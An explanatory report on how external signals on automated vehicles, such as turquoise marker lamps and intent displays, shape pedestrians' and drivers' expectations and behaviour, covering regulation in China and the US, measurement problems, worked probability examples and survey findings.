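# How external signals on automated vehicles affect what drivers and pedestrians expect, and how they behave

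## Signals on automated vehicles and the reactions researchers measure

An automated vehicle has a driving system that can do all the driving, at least in some conditions, without a person watching the road. Some carry external signals: lamps, signs, text, symbols or sounds that inform people outside the car. Research papers call such a device an external human-machine interface, or eHMI. Some eHMIs show only that the car is driving itself, while others show what it is about to do, such as stop for someone at a crosswalk. Psychologists, traffic engineers and regulators want to know whether either kind changes how dangerous the car looks to nearby drivers and pedestrians, what those people expect it to do, and how they behave.

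The idea of a special signal for automated cars goes back at least to 2011, when people argued over it as Nevada was writing its regulations for automated driving. In *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith recalls that Bruce Breslow, then head of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, called the signal the "Bresbulb."

### Levels of automation

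SAE International, which writes engineering standards for the vehicle industry, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0, a person does all the driving, possibly with the help of warnings or emergency braking. A Level 1 system either steers or controls the speed. A Level 2 system does both at once, but a person must watch the road constantly and remains the driver. A Level 3 system does all the driving in limited conditions, such as highway traffic in good weather, and the person may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over within the conditions it was designed for. A Level 5 system would work anywhere a person can drive.

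The distinction that matters for external signals is between Level 2 and Level 3. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for vehicles in the United States, makes the same distinction. Its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, even if only in certain places or conditions. A Level 2 system does not meet this definition, however well it steers, because a person is still watching the road, which is part of the driving task.

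It is hard for a pedestrian to tell a Level 2 car from a Level 3 car, because both can have the same body and a person behind the wheel with both hands in their lap. Reading a book behind the wheel breaks the rules only in the Level 2 car.

### Status, intent and motion

A status signal indicates only that a vehicle is automated or that its automation is on. The most common design is the marker lamp, which gives a steady blue-green light. Manufacturers call the color turquoise, and American regulators call it cyan. Mercedes-Benz has put these lamps on cars with its Level 3 system.

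An intent signal indicates the vehicle's next move. Waymo's driverless taxis have a roof display that can show a pedestrian symbol when the car is giving way to someone on foot. The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, a United Nations body, recommends that Level 4 and 5 systems inform other road users of their "status and intention," as Smith notes. It does not specify how.

Motion cues are what people read from a vehicle's speed, braking, distance and position, whether or not it is automated. A driver who brakes early and stops well short of a crosswalk shows an intention to yield without using a lamp. These cues are usually quick to read and hard to do without. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 meters a second, so unless it slows, it reaches a pedestrian 42 meters away in three seconds, about as long as an adult needs to walk across a single lane. The pedestrian has to decide whether the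 car is slowing, and its movement provides evidence of that. An external signal adds information only if it conveys something the movement has not already made clear, or conveys it sooner.

People also identify automated vehicles by features not intended as signals, such as a robotaxi's bulky roof sensors, company logo and empty driver's seat. The marker lamp is more informative on an ordinary-looking private car, where the person in the driver's seat may be driving, supervising or watching a film.

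### Turquoise lamps and the law

When Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot is on, lamps in the car's front and rear lights and exterior mirrors shine a continuous turquoise. By the end of 2024, this Level 3 system could drive at up to 95 km/h in the right-hand lane of a German highway. Nevada and California granted the company exemptions for the lamps at the end of 2023. In March 2025, the Stuttgart Regional Council approved them nationwide until July 2028. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Automated driving in Germany* (2025), the German approval covers testing with test vehicles, and the company hopes the results will shape the law that would later allow series production.

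The company says the lamps let police see whether the person at the wheel is allowed to do something other than drive. It chose turquoise because people notice the color quickly and can distinguish it from traffic lights, emergency lights and the other lamps on a car. It also cites tests in which turquoise did better than other colors on physiological and psychological measures, but it doesn't name the studies. Markus Schäfer, the chief technology officer, added another aim, "to promote acceptance and trust in this technology." The lamps could achieve this by making people trust the car more, even if the car did not deserve that trust.

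The lamps spread much faster in China, and on a different type of car. Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* credits Li Auto with the first ones, in 2022, a year before Mercedes-Benz. Most Chinese brands and a few Western ones, including Cadillac, also adopted them. In showrooms at a Chinese shopping mall, Smith found turquoise lamps on the bumpers, beside the headlights and on the side mirrors of vehicles from more than one manufacturer. All of those vehicles had only Level 2 features.

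Smith worries that turquoise lamps will become an unreliable signal of automation if Level 2 cars also use them. He is less concerned that shoppers will take the color as proof of self-driving, because he doubts that the public links turquoise with automation yet. A police officer who sees a lit car with someone asleep inside needs to know whether that person should be awake, and if Level 2 cars carry the same lamp, the answer becomes "maybe no but also maybe yes." As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 automated vehicles pass along a street in a day with their lamps on, and no other car has such a lamp. Every lit lamp then marks a car that is driving itself. If 60 Level 2 cars also pass with their lamps on, only one in four lit lamps does. The makers of the automated vehicles cannot fix this, which is why Smith wants regulators everywhere to watch for turquoise on new, imported and retrofitted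 vehicles.

When he wrote, he had seen almost no such lamps on private cars in traffic. By the summer of 2026 there were hundreds of thousands of them on Chinese roads, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reportedly moved to bar them from newly certified vehicles (TechNode, *China reportedly moves to bar blue ADAS lights on newly certified vehicle*, 2026). Gasgoo's *External Driver-Assistance Indicator Lights Banned for Failing to Meet China's National Standards* (2026) reported that the ban covered passenger cars newly certified from July 27. The lamps were reportedly barred because of their color. China's lighting standard, GB 4785, in force since July 2020, permits white, yellow, amber and red lamps on the outside of a car, but not blue. Carscoops reported that road users had also complained that some lamps were too bright and some sat at eye level, where they could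 distract other drivers. The ministry had not yet decided whether owners of existing cars could keep using theirs.

A Level 3 car with a turquoise lamp would have broken the color rule just as a Level 2 car did, so the July order did not rest on Smith's argument. The ministry came much closer to his view on October 20, 2026, when it published a draft revision of the lighting standard that would reserve blue-green for automated driving and ban the lamps on any car without a system of Level 3 or above. All the lamps would turn on together when such a system takes over, stay on while it drives, and turn off together when it stops driving, according to 新华网's *国标拟新增自动驾驶系统标志灯要求 L2及以下禁用* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. A car with a Level 3 system would have to keep them off while running in a Level 2 mode.

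*智驾“小蓝灯”迎来国标，拟启用“蓝绿色”标志灯* (刘, 2026), a report from the Chinese business press, gives more details of the draft. The lamps would be optional on Level 3 cars, at the front, rear and sides, and drivers could not switch them on or off manually. The public can comment until December 19, 2026, and the proposed starting date is January 1, 2028. The report also quotes Wang Yu, secretary-general of an industry association, who had argued in August that a lamp should come on only when responsibility for the driving shifts. Wang sees the lamp as a notice of responsibility, which a Level 2 car does not need because its driver is responsible throughout.

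Two other clauses in the Chinese draft would affect intent signals. Apart from illuminated badges, exterior lamps could not display text, and their patterns could not form human or animal faces with an expression. Experimental signals have often used text or faces. For example, the Swedish engineering firm Semcon showed a concept car in 2016 that displayed a smile to pedestrians. If the draft becomes law, many of the devices researchers have tested could not be sold in their tested form in China, the world's largest car market.

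In the United States, the current federal lighting rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 108, bars any additional lamp that impairs the effectiveness of the required ones. In September 2025 NHTSA announced that it would revise this rule, along with several others, for automated vehicles without manual controls. The agency released its proposal, "Modernization of FMVSS No. 108 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles," on October 23, 2026. ADS stands for automated driving system.

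The proposal would allow, but not require, manufacturers to fit cyan marker lamps. According to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, a car could have one or two lamps on the front, the rear and each side, for a total of four to eight. Every lamp would be at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground and separate from the car's other lights. The lamps would shine steadily and switch on and off together. They could be on only while the automated system is driving and nobody is expected to watch the road, and would have to turn off as soon as someone is. Manufacturers could not add further cyan strips along the body.

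NHTSA hopes that one standard lamp design will help police and other road users recognize automated cars and prevent a patchwork of signals that could confuse or distract drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car* (2026). The agency has not quantified the safety benefit and cites a lack of information as its reason for not making the lamps compulsory, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026). The comment period ended on November 25, 2026, and the rule was still a proposal in early December. Such proposals often take several months or more to become final.

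Under both the Chinese and American drafts, a lit lamp would mean that the car is driving itself and that no person in it has to watch the road. The lamp would not indicate what the car is about to do. Because both drafts make the lamp optional, a car without a lit one might have a human driver or might be a robotaxi whose operator preferred to leave the lamps off.

### What researchers measure

NHTSA's missing number is hard to supply, partly because "safer" can mean several things in this research. Six outcomes come up repeatedly.

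| Outcome | Meaning | Usual way of measuring it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived crash risk | How likely, or how severe, a person judges a collision with the vehicle to be | An estimate of the chance of a crash, or a rating of how bad it would be |
| Perceived safety | How safe a person feels near the vehicle | A rating from "very unsafe" to "very safe" |
| Trust | Willingness to rely on the vehicle to behave as expected | Agreement with statements such as "I could depend on this car" |
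| Acceptance | Willingness to share everyday traffic with automated vehicles | Survey questions about having them on local roads |
| Willingness to cross | Readiness to step out in front of the vehicle at a given moment | A yes or no, or a button that participants hold down for as long as they would cross |
| Observed behavior | What people actually do near the vehicle | For pedestrians, the delay before stepping out and the gap they accept; for drivers, speed, following distance and lane changes |

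The outcomes in the upper part of the table are opinions or feelings, which researchers measure by asking participants. Willingness to cross falls between opinion and behavior, because participants hold down a button in a laboratory but face no danger. Only the last row records behavior, and it matters whether that behavior was observed on a real road.

Most experiments measure perceived safety. It takes one question, and everyone can answer it. But a rise in perceived safety is not a fall in crash risk, and the two can even rise together. Consider a pedestrian and an approaching car. For a collision to happen, the pedestrian has to step out before the car has slowed, the car has to fail to stop, and neither of them can manage to dodge the other. The chance of a collision is therefore a product:

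P(collision) = P(steps out early) × P(car fails to stop, given an early step) × P(neither dodges, given both)

Suppose that without a signal, 10 pedestrians in 100 step out early, 1 car in 1,000 then fails to stop, and half of those failures end in a collision. That is one collision in 20,000 encounters. If a signal makes people feel safer, so that 40 in 100 step out early, and the other two rates stay the same, the collision rate rises to one in 5,000. Every safety rating in a study of the signal could go up even though the risk of collision had quadrupled. These figures are made up, but the reasoning applies generally because a signal changes how pedestrians behave without changing the car's brakes.

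A signal can also lower the risk. If it helps people to step out early only in front of cars that are going to stop, the second term of the formula shrinks, perhaps by more than the first one grows. An average rating doesn't show whether a signal lowers or raises the risk. A better test has participants meet some cars that give way and some that do not. A signal that raises the ratings of both by the same amount has only made people bolder, whereas one that widens the gap between the ratings has helped people tell which cars will stop, and this protects them. Researchers use the term "overtrust" for confidence in a signal or a vehicle that exceeds its real reliability.

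Crashes are too rare to count in experiments. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, far more than any experiment covers. Researchers who want a measure more closely tied to danger than ratings use near misses. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds before two road users would hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction. Short times are much more common than crashes, though how closely they track the crash rate is debatable.

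Expectations are even harder to measure. An expectation here is a person's prediction of what the vehicle will do next, such as stop, carry on, swerve or wait. Researchers in this field seldom ask about it directly. An encounter at a crosswalk lasts a few seconds, and people act on their prediction without putting it into words. Asking during the encounter interrupts the behavior under study and can change the prediction, since someone who hears "Do you think the car will stop?" starts looking for signs that it might not. People asked afterwards already know what the car did and may adjust their memory to match. So researchers usually record when a person crosses, or how safe the person felt, and infer the expectation from that.

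Inferring what people expect from how they act is unreliable, because one action fits several expectations. A pedestrian who hangs back from a car with a turquoise lamp may expect it not to stop, or may expect it to stop and just want to look at it. Someone who steps out promptly may believe the car will give way, or may have judged the gap wide enough to cross even if it doesn't, in which case the signal played no part. Similarly, a driver may drop back behind a car with its lamp lit out of fear of sudden braking or out of curiosity. Some experimenters instead stop a video partway and ask what the car will do next. This gives a direct answer, but the participants are seated and in no danger, and the question makes them aware that the car's next move is in doubt.

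## How a signal could change what road users expect

An intent signal is direct evidence about a car's next move. If a light usually comes on before the car stops and rarely comes on otherwise, someone who sees it has a reason to expect a stop. A status signal changes expectations only through what people already believe about automated vehicles, for instance that they are cautious or unreliable.

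### Intent signals as evidence

The strength of this evidence can be worked out with an example, in which all the numbers are invented. A pedestrian at a crosswalk without traffic lights thinks an approaching car will yield with probability 0.6. The car has an intent light, which comes on in 90% of the approaches in which it yields and, by mistake, in 2% of those in which it does not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the car will yield once the light is on is:

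P(yields | light) = (0.6 × 0.90) / (0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.02) ≈ 0.985

In 1,000 approaches, the car would yield 600 times and show the light in 540 of them. It would drive on 400 times and show the light in 8. The car would yield in only 60 of the 452 approaches where it shows no light, so a pedestrian who sees no light should lower the probability that the car will yield to about 0.13. This holds only if the pedestrian knows that the car has such a light, because on a car without one, the absence of a light gives no information about whether it will yield.

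Whether to cross also depends on how bad being hit is compared with waiting. Suppose that waiting does the pedestrian harm D, being hit does harm L, and a pedestrian who steps out in front of a car that doesn't yield is hit. Crossing is then better than waiting when the probability that the car won't yield is below D/L. If L is 20 times D, the probability that the car will yield has to be at least 0.95, so it is better to wait at 0.6 and to cross at 0.985.

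A small rise in false signals can undo this. If the light comes on in 10% of non-yielding approaches instead of 2%, the probability after seeing it is 0.93, and the pedestrian should stay on the curb. The break-even rate is about 7%. Missed signals do less damage. If the light came on in only half of the yielding approaches, with the false rate still at 2%, the probability would be 0.97. A working light can also give a false signal. *External human–machine interfaces* (De Winter and Dodou, 2022), a survey of the arguments for and against these devices, mentions a car that lights up because it is stopping for someone farther down the road and has not detected the nearer pedestrian. Experiments on overtrust have staged such failures.

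A ratio of 20 is low for a collision with a car. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) used hypothetical payoffs of −1 for waiting, +1 for walking and −1,000 for a crash. A pedestrian with those payoffs should step out only if the car is more than 99.8% likely to yield. Even the better light in the example falls short of that, so the pedestrian would still want to see the car slow down. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) found that an explicit message that the car would yield made participants more willing to cross, though they still relied on the car's motion.

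How much a light helps people recognize what a car is doing depends on the maneuver. In *Effect of vehicle external acceleration signal light on pedestrian-vehicle interaction*, Li, Pan and Xiang (2023) put a lamp on a car's roof that turned green when the car slowed, red when it sped up and white at constant speed. Their 33 participants stood beside a crosswalk and judged what the car was doing. They recognized braking 94% of the time without the lamp and 97% with it, and acceleration 67% of the time without it and 100% with it. None of them had to cross, so these figures don't show whether the lamp would change how pedestrians behave.

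The timing of a signal also matters. In a virtual reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues (2019), described by de Winter and Dodou, cars started braking 35 meters from the pedestrian. People felt safe to cross earlier when cars displayed signals, and the effect was largest when the signal came on at 50 meters, before the car began to brake.

In *Pre-instruction for Pedestrians Interacting Autonomous Vehicles with eHMI*, Liu and Hirayama (2023) describe how a pedestrian decides whether to cross. The pedestrian notices the car, works out what it is doing, predicts what it will do next, and compares the resulting risk with the level of risk they are willing to accept. The last step comes from risk homeostasis theory, according to which people who feel safer take more chances until the risk they perceive is back at its usual level. If that is right, people will respond to a good signal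 by crossing sooner, which will offset some of the safety it provides.

The calculation also assumes that people know what the light means. Liu and Hirayama's car displayed the Japanese word *ugokimasen*, roughly "not moving," once it had stopped. They chose the word partly because it is vague enough for a pedestrian to take it to mean that the car had broken down.

### Status signals and prior beliefs

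A marker lamp is equally likely to be lit on an automated car that will yield and on one that won't, so it cannot help anyone tell the two apart. It can, however, lead observers to judge the car by what they expect of automated vehicles rather than of traffic in general. In another example with invented numbers, two pedestrians both expect an ordinary driver to yield 60% of the time. One believes that automated cars yield 97% of the time, while the other has read about robotaxi failures and believes they yield only 40% of the time. When they see the same lamp, the first pedestrian steps out because she now thinks the car is more likely to yield, and the second waits because he thinks it is less likely to.

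The Level 2 cars Smith worried about would weaken the effect in both cases. If one lit lamp in four belongs to an automated car, the first pedestrian's expectation rises only from 0.60 to 0.69.

Drivers can also draw opposite conclusions from the lamp. A driver who thinks automated cars brake without warning will leave a longer gap behind one, while a driver who thinks they drive cautiously may pull out in front of one.

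A status signal can also stop people from misreading the person in the driver's seat. A pedestrian who sees someone behind the wheel looking at a phone has good reason to hold back, unless the car is driving itself. De Winter and Dodou consider information about the driving mode especially useful in such cases and when a car behaves indecisively.

People with no settled beliefs about automated cars may learn from a label that a car is automated but still not know what it will do. Liu and Hirayama had 32 people cross in front of a car in an underground parking lot. When the car appeared to have no driver and carried only a sign saying it was in autonomous mode, participants found it harder to interpret than the same car with a visible driver. After the researchers explained the *ugokimasen* display, the ratings returned to about the level for the human driver. However, the visible driver had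 waved people across, so the car with the sign lacked a gesture as well as a driver. Everyone also met the conditions in the same order, so practice may explain some of the later improvement.

### The game of chicken

Of the beliefs a status signal might call up, the one researchers have argued over most is that an automated car will always stop. In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses, but if neither swerves, both crash. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of his journal article on pedestrians and automated vehicles, argued that people and cars play a version of it at every crosswalk without a signal. The payoffs from Şahin and colleagues show how it works:

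| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian walks |
|---|---|---|
| **Car yields** | Car −1, pedestrian −1 | Car −1, pedestrian +1 |
| **Car drives on** | Car +1, pedestrian −1 | Car −100, pedestrian −1,000 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Either the car yields and the pedestrian walks, or the car drives on and the pedestrian waits. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. On most streets today, Millard-Ball wrote, pedestrians give way even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or not looking. If people know that a car will always yield, the bottom row no longer applies. The pedestrian is then choosing between −1 and +1 and will walk every time, while the car loses time at every encounter. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes Millard-Ball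 as writing that, for the passenger, this would be like driving down a street full of unaccompanied five-year-olds.

Human drivers could do the same. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes how an aggressive driver could force an overcautious car to give up its right of way.

The argument holds only if people know which cars are automated, as Millard-Ball acknowledged, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self-driving cars into traffic jam hell*. A marker lamp could show them. Suppose that automated cars always stop, human drivers stop 60% of the time, and a pedestrian steps out only when 95% sure that the car will stop. Without lamps, the pedestrian would step out in front of a random car only once at least seven in eight cars were automated. With lamps, the pedestrian would step out in front of any marked car, even if it were the only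 one in town. Şahin and colleagues note that some companies have left their test cars unmarked to avoid this kind of bullying.

An intent signal gives pedestrians less opportunity to take advantage of the car than a marker lamp does. If the signal comes on only when the car was already going to yield, a pedestrian who responds to it isn't changing what the car does, whereas someone who sees a marker lamp and steps out is forcing the car to yield.

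Şahin and colleagues tested the incentive in virtual reality. They told 36 participants that automated cars would always yield and that human drivers might not, then had them deliver pizzas across a busy street for points. Participants crossed through a short gap in traffic 26% of the time when the next car had a human driver and 73% when it was automated. They could also ask a human driver to stop with a hand gesture, which worked half the time. When the researchers compared only decisions with equal crash risk, the crossing rates were 72% for human-driven cars and 71% for automated ones. This comparison is weaker because it leaves out people who had already crossed in front of a human driver without asking. Still, it suggests that participants were responding to the risk rather than to automation as such. Because participants were told that automated cars would always yield, the experiment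 cannot show whether a lamp on a real street would lead anyone to believe it.

### Why people might not exploit a cautious car

A car can stop only for someone it has detected, and only if it has room. Millard-Ball limited his claim to places where sight lines and speeds leave enough braking distance. At 50 km/h, a car braking hard needs about 14 meters. With the payoffs in the table, a pedestrian who thinks there is a one-in-500 chance that the car won't stop will stay on the curb. Some experimental signals address this doubt directly, such as the "I SEE YOU" display that Epke and colleagues (2021) tested. Removing the doubt would also give people one less reason not to cross in front of the car.

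The law can discourage pedestrians from stepping into the road. Millard-Ball expected that some cities might put up fences, remove crosswalks and enforce jaywalking rules more strictly. In the pizza game, participants could lose their points when a police officer was present, and crossing fell to 16%, from 38% when they were alone.

The evidence on social norms is weaker. In the same game, a mother and child waiting at the curb made no difference to whether players crossed, and the crossing rate was 39%. The rate rose to 74% when another pedestrian walked out, but that character also stopped the traffic, so following was safe as well as socially acceptable.

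People may also feel less bound by norms toward a machine. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, compared people in the United States and Japan in a game played for money. After a partner had trusted them, players could share the gains or take everything. In the United States, 75% shared with a human partner and 34% with an AI. In Japan the figures were 66% and 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. Americans who took everything from an AI also felt much less guilty about it than Japanese players did. Players were told when their partner was an AI, much as a status signal would show road users that a car is automated. Knowing this made Americans less cooperative, even though most expected the AI to cooperate. But the players faced no physical danger, unlike pedestrians, and a pedestrian who holds up an automated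 car may also delay the people inside it.

Another solution is to build cars that do not always yield. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tried this with a small automated vehicle. As the vehicle and a pedestrian approached the same point, the vehicle repeatedly chose between full and half speed. It became more likely to slow as they got closer, but there was always some chance that it would not. The 27 participants made 20 crossings each. They also gave way more often as the distance shrank, much as the researchers' model predicted, and they won 57% of the contested moments.

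However, the vehicle moved at only 0.2 meters a second and had a safety operator on board. The model fitted best when a collision was treated as no worse than losing three seconds, which is unrealistic for a real car. The operator had to make three emergency stops, all for participants who later said they were deliberately testing the operator and would otherwise have been less aggressive. They pushed in because they trusted someone to stop the vehicle, as Millard-Ball's argument implies people would.

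### Five rival predictions

These arguments, together with objections about attention, lead to five predictions about behavior near a car with a signal.

| Prediction | Why it might happen | Pedestrians would | Drivers would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calmer behavior | The car is easier to predict | Hesitate less in front of cars that are going to stop | Follow and merge more smoothly |
| Exploitation | People expect the car to give way whatever they do | Step out before it slows | Cut in closer or force their way through junctions |
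| Avoidance | People distrust the car or are unsure of it | Wait longer or let it pass | Keep farther back or change lanes |
| Distraction | The signal draws attention away from other things | Look at the car and miss other traffic | React later to other hazards |
| No change | People miss the signal or rely on motion cues | Cross as they would in front of any car | Drive as they would near any car |

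De Winter and Dodou discuss evidence for the last two. More lights on more cars could distract people, but pedestrians in real traffic have often failed to notice a signal.

Some of these predictions are hard to tell apart. A shorter delay before crossing fits both calmer behavior and exploitation, which differ in whether the car had begun to yield when the person stepped out. The average delay may also stay the same because some people step out a second sooner and others a second later.

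The same person may also behave differently with experience. Şahin and colleagues cite a virtual reality study in which 180 participants waited longer to cross when the traffic included automated cars, the opposite of what happened in the pizza game. They suggest the results may differ because their own participants had been told that automated cars always yield, to imitate pedestrians who have lived with such cars for years. If so, people would avoid a town's first marked cars and begin to exploit them later, after seeing enough of them stop.

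## Surveys and interviews on identifying automated vehicles

People can avoid or exploit automated vehicles only if they can identify them. In surveys, large majorities say they want to know which vehicles are automated. People who encounter driverless cars every week can usually tell, and they mostly ask to be shown what the car has detected and what it will do next.

### The Driverless Futures surveys

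For *Driverless Futures?*, Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,860 British adults in late 2021. They recruited participants through online panels used by the survey company Qualtrics, set quotas for age and gender, and weighted the answers to correct the remaining imbalances. Such panels reach only part of the population, so the researchers advise caution in applying the results to the whole country.

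Participants first read a short definition of self-driving vehicles, which covered both vehicles that always drive themselves and vehicles that sometimes have a human driver. They then rated their agreement with a statement that people sharing the road must be able to tell when a vehicle is driving itself, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with a separate "don't know" option. In the researchers' own weighted results, 86% agreed. Some accounts give 87%, including *Debate worth having*, an article from the digital mapping company HERE Technologies. The article also reports that 4% disagreed.

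The same people also wanted self-driving vehicles to fit in with other traffic. Again, 86% said the vehicles must follow the same rules as everyone else, and 66% rejected letting them drive closer to other vehicles because they react faster. Tennant and colleagues point out that this is in tension with wanting the cars to stand out. A marker lamp could satisfy both wishes, since it changes how the car looks but not how it drives.

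The team repeated the survey with 1,890 Americans in early 2022, and 79% agreed with the statement about identification. The sample included 152 people from the county around Phoenix, where companies had run self-driving vehicles on the streets for several years. Even there, Tennant and colleagues found that just over half had never seen the vehicles or did not know about them, and only three people had used one. Most respondents in both countries therefore had to imagine encountering a self-driving vehicle when they answered.

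### Why experts disagree

For comparison, Tennant and colleagues put the same statement to 80 people with a professional or other close interest in self-driving vehicles. They invited 48 of them directly and recruited the other 32 through Reddit forums. Almost 90% were men, and 37 worked on developing the technology. Only 46% of the 80 agreed that it must be clear when a vehicle is driving itself.

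The summary of the British report also states that 61% of the experts rejected the idea. This figure and the 46% who agreed cannot both be right, because they add up to 107%. The 46% appears in all three of the team's reports and fits HERE Technologies' account, in which nearly half agreed and almost a third disagreed. The sample is too small and too hand-picked to represent the industry, but the 40-point gap between these experts and the British public is unlikely to be due to chance.

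HERE Technologies sets out arguments for and against labelling automated vehicles. Supporters of labels argue that anyone sharing a road with a test vehicle is part of the experiment and should be able to consent to it. They also argue that automated cars may behave unusually, so other drivers need a chance to respond, for instance by leaving more room. Jack Stilgoe, one of the survey's researchers, adds that pedestrians often make eye contact to check that a driver has seen them, so it is important to know who or what is in control. The article opens with a police officer in San Francisco who stopped a car for driving at night without headlights and found nobody inside. The car, a Cruise robotaxi, then pulled away across an intersection.

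Opponents worry that people who recognize a test car will treat it differently, which would distort the data developers collect and what the car learns from it. A label might also shift blame for a crash onto the other driver, because that driver had been warned. Opponents also argue that labels could distract drivers and that another rule could slow innovation. The experts in the survey were also more worried than the public that pedestrians would take advantage of cautious cars.

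The consent argument is weak because a label tells pedestrians about the test, but they can decline only by leaving the street. The argument about data holds only if the cars will be unrecognizable once they are on sale. If they will carry lamps or visible sensors, developers need to know how people behave around a car they can recognize. Much of the dispute depends on a shared prediction that people will act differently near a marked car. Supporters expect people to be more careful, while opponents expect them to take advantage of the car.

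### The motoring clubs

AAA, the American motoring club, asked US drivers in 2021 what would make them feel safe around self-driving vehicles. According to AutoInc.'s *Drivers should know if they are sharing the road*, 62% chose clear markings, 60% separate lanes for self-driving vehicles, and 31% limits on the hours or days when they could use the roads. The Apopka Voice's *Most Americans are not ready for self driving cars* reports that AAA's annual survey ran from January 15 to 17 that year and used a probability-based panel. Researchers choose members of such panels at random instead of letting people volunteer, so the sample represents the population better than an ordinary online panel would.

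Nearly half of the drivers (47%) said they would feel less safe sharing a highway with self-driving vehicles, and 13% said they would feel safer. The published percentages do not show whether markings would reassure those who would feel less safe. If the 47% and the 62% who chose markings are both shares of all drivers surveyed, as few as 9% of drivers could be in both groups. Separate lanes were almost as popular as markings, and someone who would feel safe only when separated from automated cars has not accepted sharing the road with them.

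Of the 36% who opposed testing on public roads, 77% cited the safety of sharing the road and 62% cited uncertainty about who would be responsible for a crash, while only half said that drivers would not know whether a nearby vehicle was self-driving. *When Will We Trust Self-Driving Cars?*, an article from Harvard's Belfer Center, AAA's partner, lists four conditions for public trust: being able to identify an automated vehicle, predictable behavior, reliable technology and clear responsibility after a crash.

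The German motoring club ADAC (2025) makes a more practical case in its position paper on marker lamps. It points to situations in which drivers use eye contact and gestures to settle who goes first, such as on a narrow stretch of road, at a busy junction or at the scene of an accident. An automated car responds to gestures poorly or not at all. The person in its driver's seat may wave another driver through, but the wave doesn't affect what the car does. Seeing a lit lamp, the other driver would know to ignore the wave and not to expect an answer to one of their own.

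People need only know what the lamp means to get this benefit, whether they think automated cars are cautious or dangerous. ADAC wants the lamps to be visible from all sides, uniform in color and shape, well away from the car's other signals, and not dazzling. It also hopes that a common standard will limit manufacturers' use of lights for marketing. The club assumes that automated cars will drive defensively, but it does not discuss whether people would take advantage of a marked car's caution.

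### People who meet driverless cars every week

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with little experience of automated cars, but for *It's just another car driving* (2025), Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 residents of American cities where driverless cars operate. A recruitment agency supplied 43 of them, seven came from a Reddit forum about self-driving cars, and those seven introduced two more. The researchers excluded anyone who said they never encountered the cars. Most participants who gave details encountered them at least once a week, on foot or while driving, and 82% had a university degree. The journal received the paper in April 2024, so the interviews describe robotaxis from that time or earlier.

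The interviews took place over Zoom and lasted about 45 minutes. The researchers grouped the answers into themes and counted how many people raised each one, using ChatGPT as a second reader. These counts may understate support for an idea, because a person who never mentioned a label might well have wanted one if asked.

Almost all participants could recognize an automated car. Fifty of the 52 mentioned its sensors, 34 the lack of a driver, 23 the company's branding and 22 the cars' consistent make, model or color. Seven said they had confused the cars with ride-hailing or mapping vehicles.

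Participants found it harder to tell what the automated cars were doing. With human drivers, 31 participants mentioned making eye contact and 20 mentioned hand signals or movements of the head or body. Far fewer tried these with an automated car, though nine reported making eye contact with one. Thirty-three mentioned the cars' turn signals, headlights or hazard lights, which every car has. Seventeen described responding to a vehicle's movement, such as whether it slowed or kept its speed. Even with these cues, 20 people were unsure whether the car had detected them, and 25 complained that it did not communicate clearly.

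The researchers also asked what external signals might add:

| Theme | Participants who raised it (of 52) |
|---|---|
| Displays with symbols or text | 37 |
| Cooperative messages, including instructions such as "Walk" | 36 |
| What the car is about to do | 32 |
| Whether the car has detected them | 30 |
| The car's status or abilities, for example a "student driver" label | 24 |
| Lights or light strips | 18 |
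| No need for signals, because the car already drives cautiously | 16 |
| Whether a person or the automation is driving | 10 |
| Signals only until people have learned to trust the cars | 8 |
| A label reading "automated" | 6 |

Only six people asked for a label identifying automated vehicles, whereas 86% of the British sample seemed to want one. The two results are compatible, because a robotaxi covered in sensors is easy to recognize without a label. Ten people wanted to know who was driving, particularly in Teslas, because bystanders can't tell whether the person or the Level 2 system is in control.

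The large numbers near the top of the table may overstate how useful people would find external signals. The interviewers asked directly when people would rely on the signals and how useful they would be, and people can easily think of a use for a device when asked for one. The 16 who saw no need for signals said that, in their experience, the cars already drove carefully enough.

Interviews in *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024) suggest that people can still want to identify automated cars after first encountering one. The 37 interviewees had encountered a driverless vehicle in a controlled experiment. Most wanted to be able to tell such vehicles from ordinary ones, for reasons that included safety, predictability and knowing who was accountable after an accident. A smaller group did not, because they trusted the vehicle,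 thought a marking might distract people, or preferred to treat all vehicles alike. Most participants had felt safe, but they attributed this partly to the vehicle's low speed and the controlled setting.

### Who says they would take advantage

When Nordhoff and colleagues asked about behavior, people mentioned being cautious around automated cars more often than taking advantage of them. Nineteen people mentioned being more careful, 17 letting the cars pass first and 15 leaving more distance. One pedestrian said of crossing in front of such a car, "I'll wait for it to go." Ten people mentioned taking advantage of the cars by cutting them off, slowing them down or stepping out in front of them.

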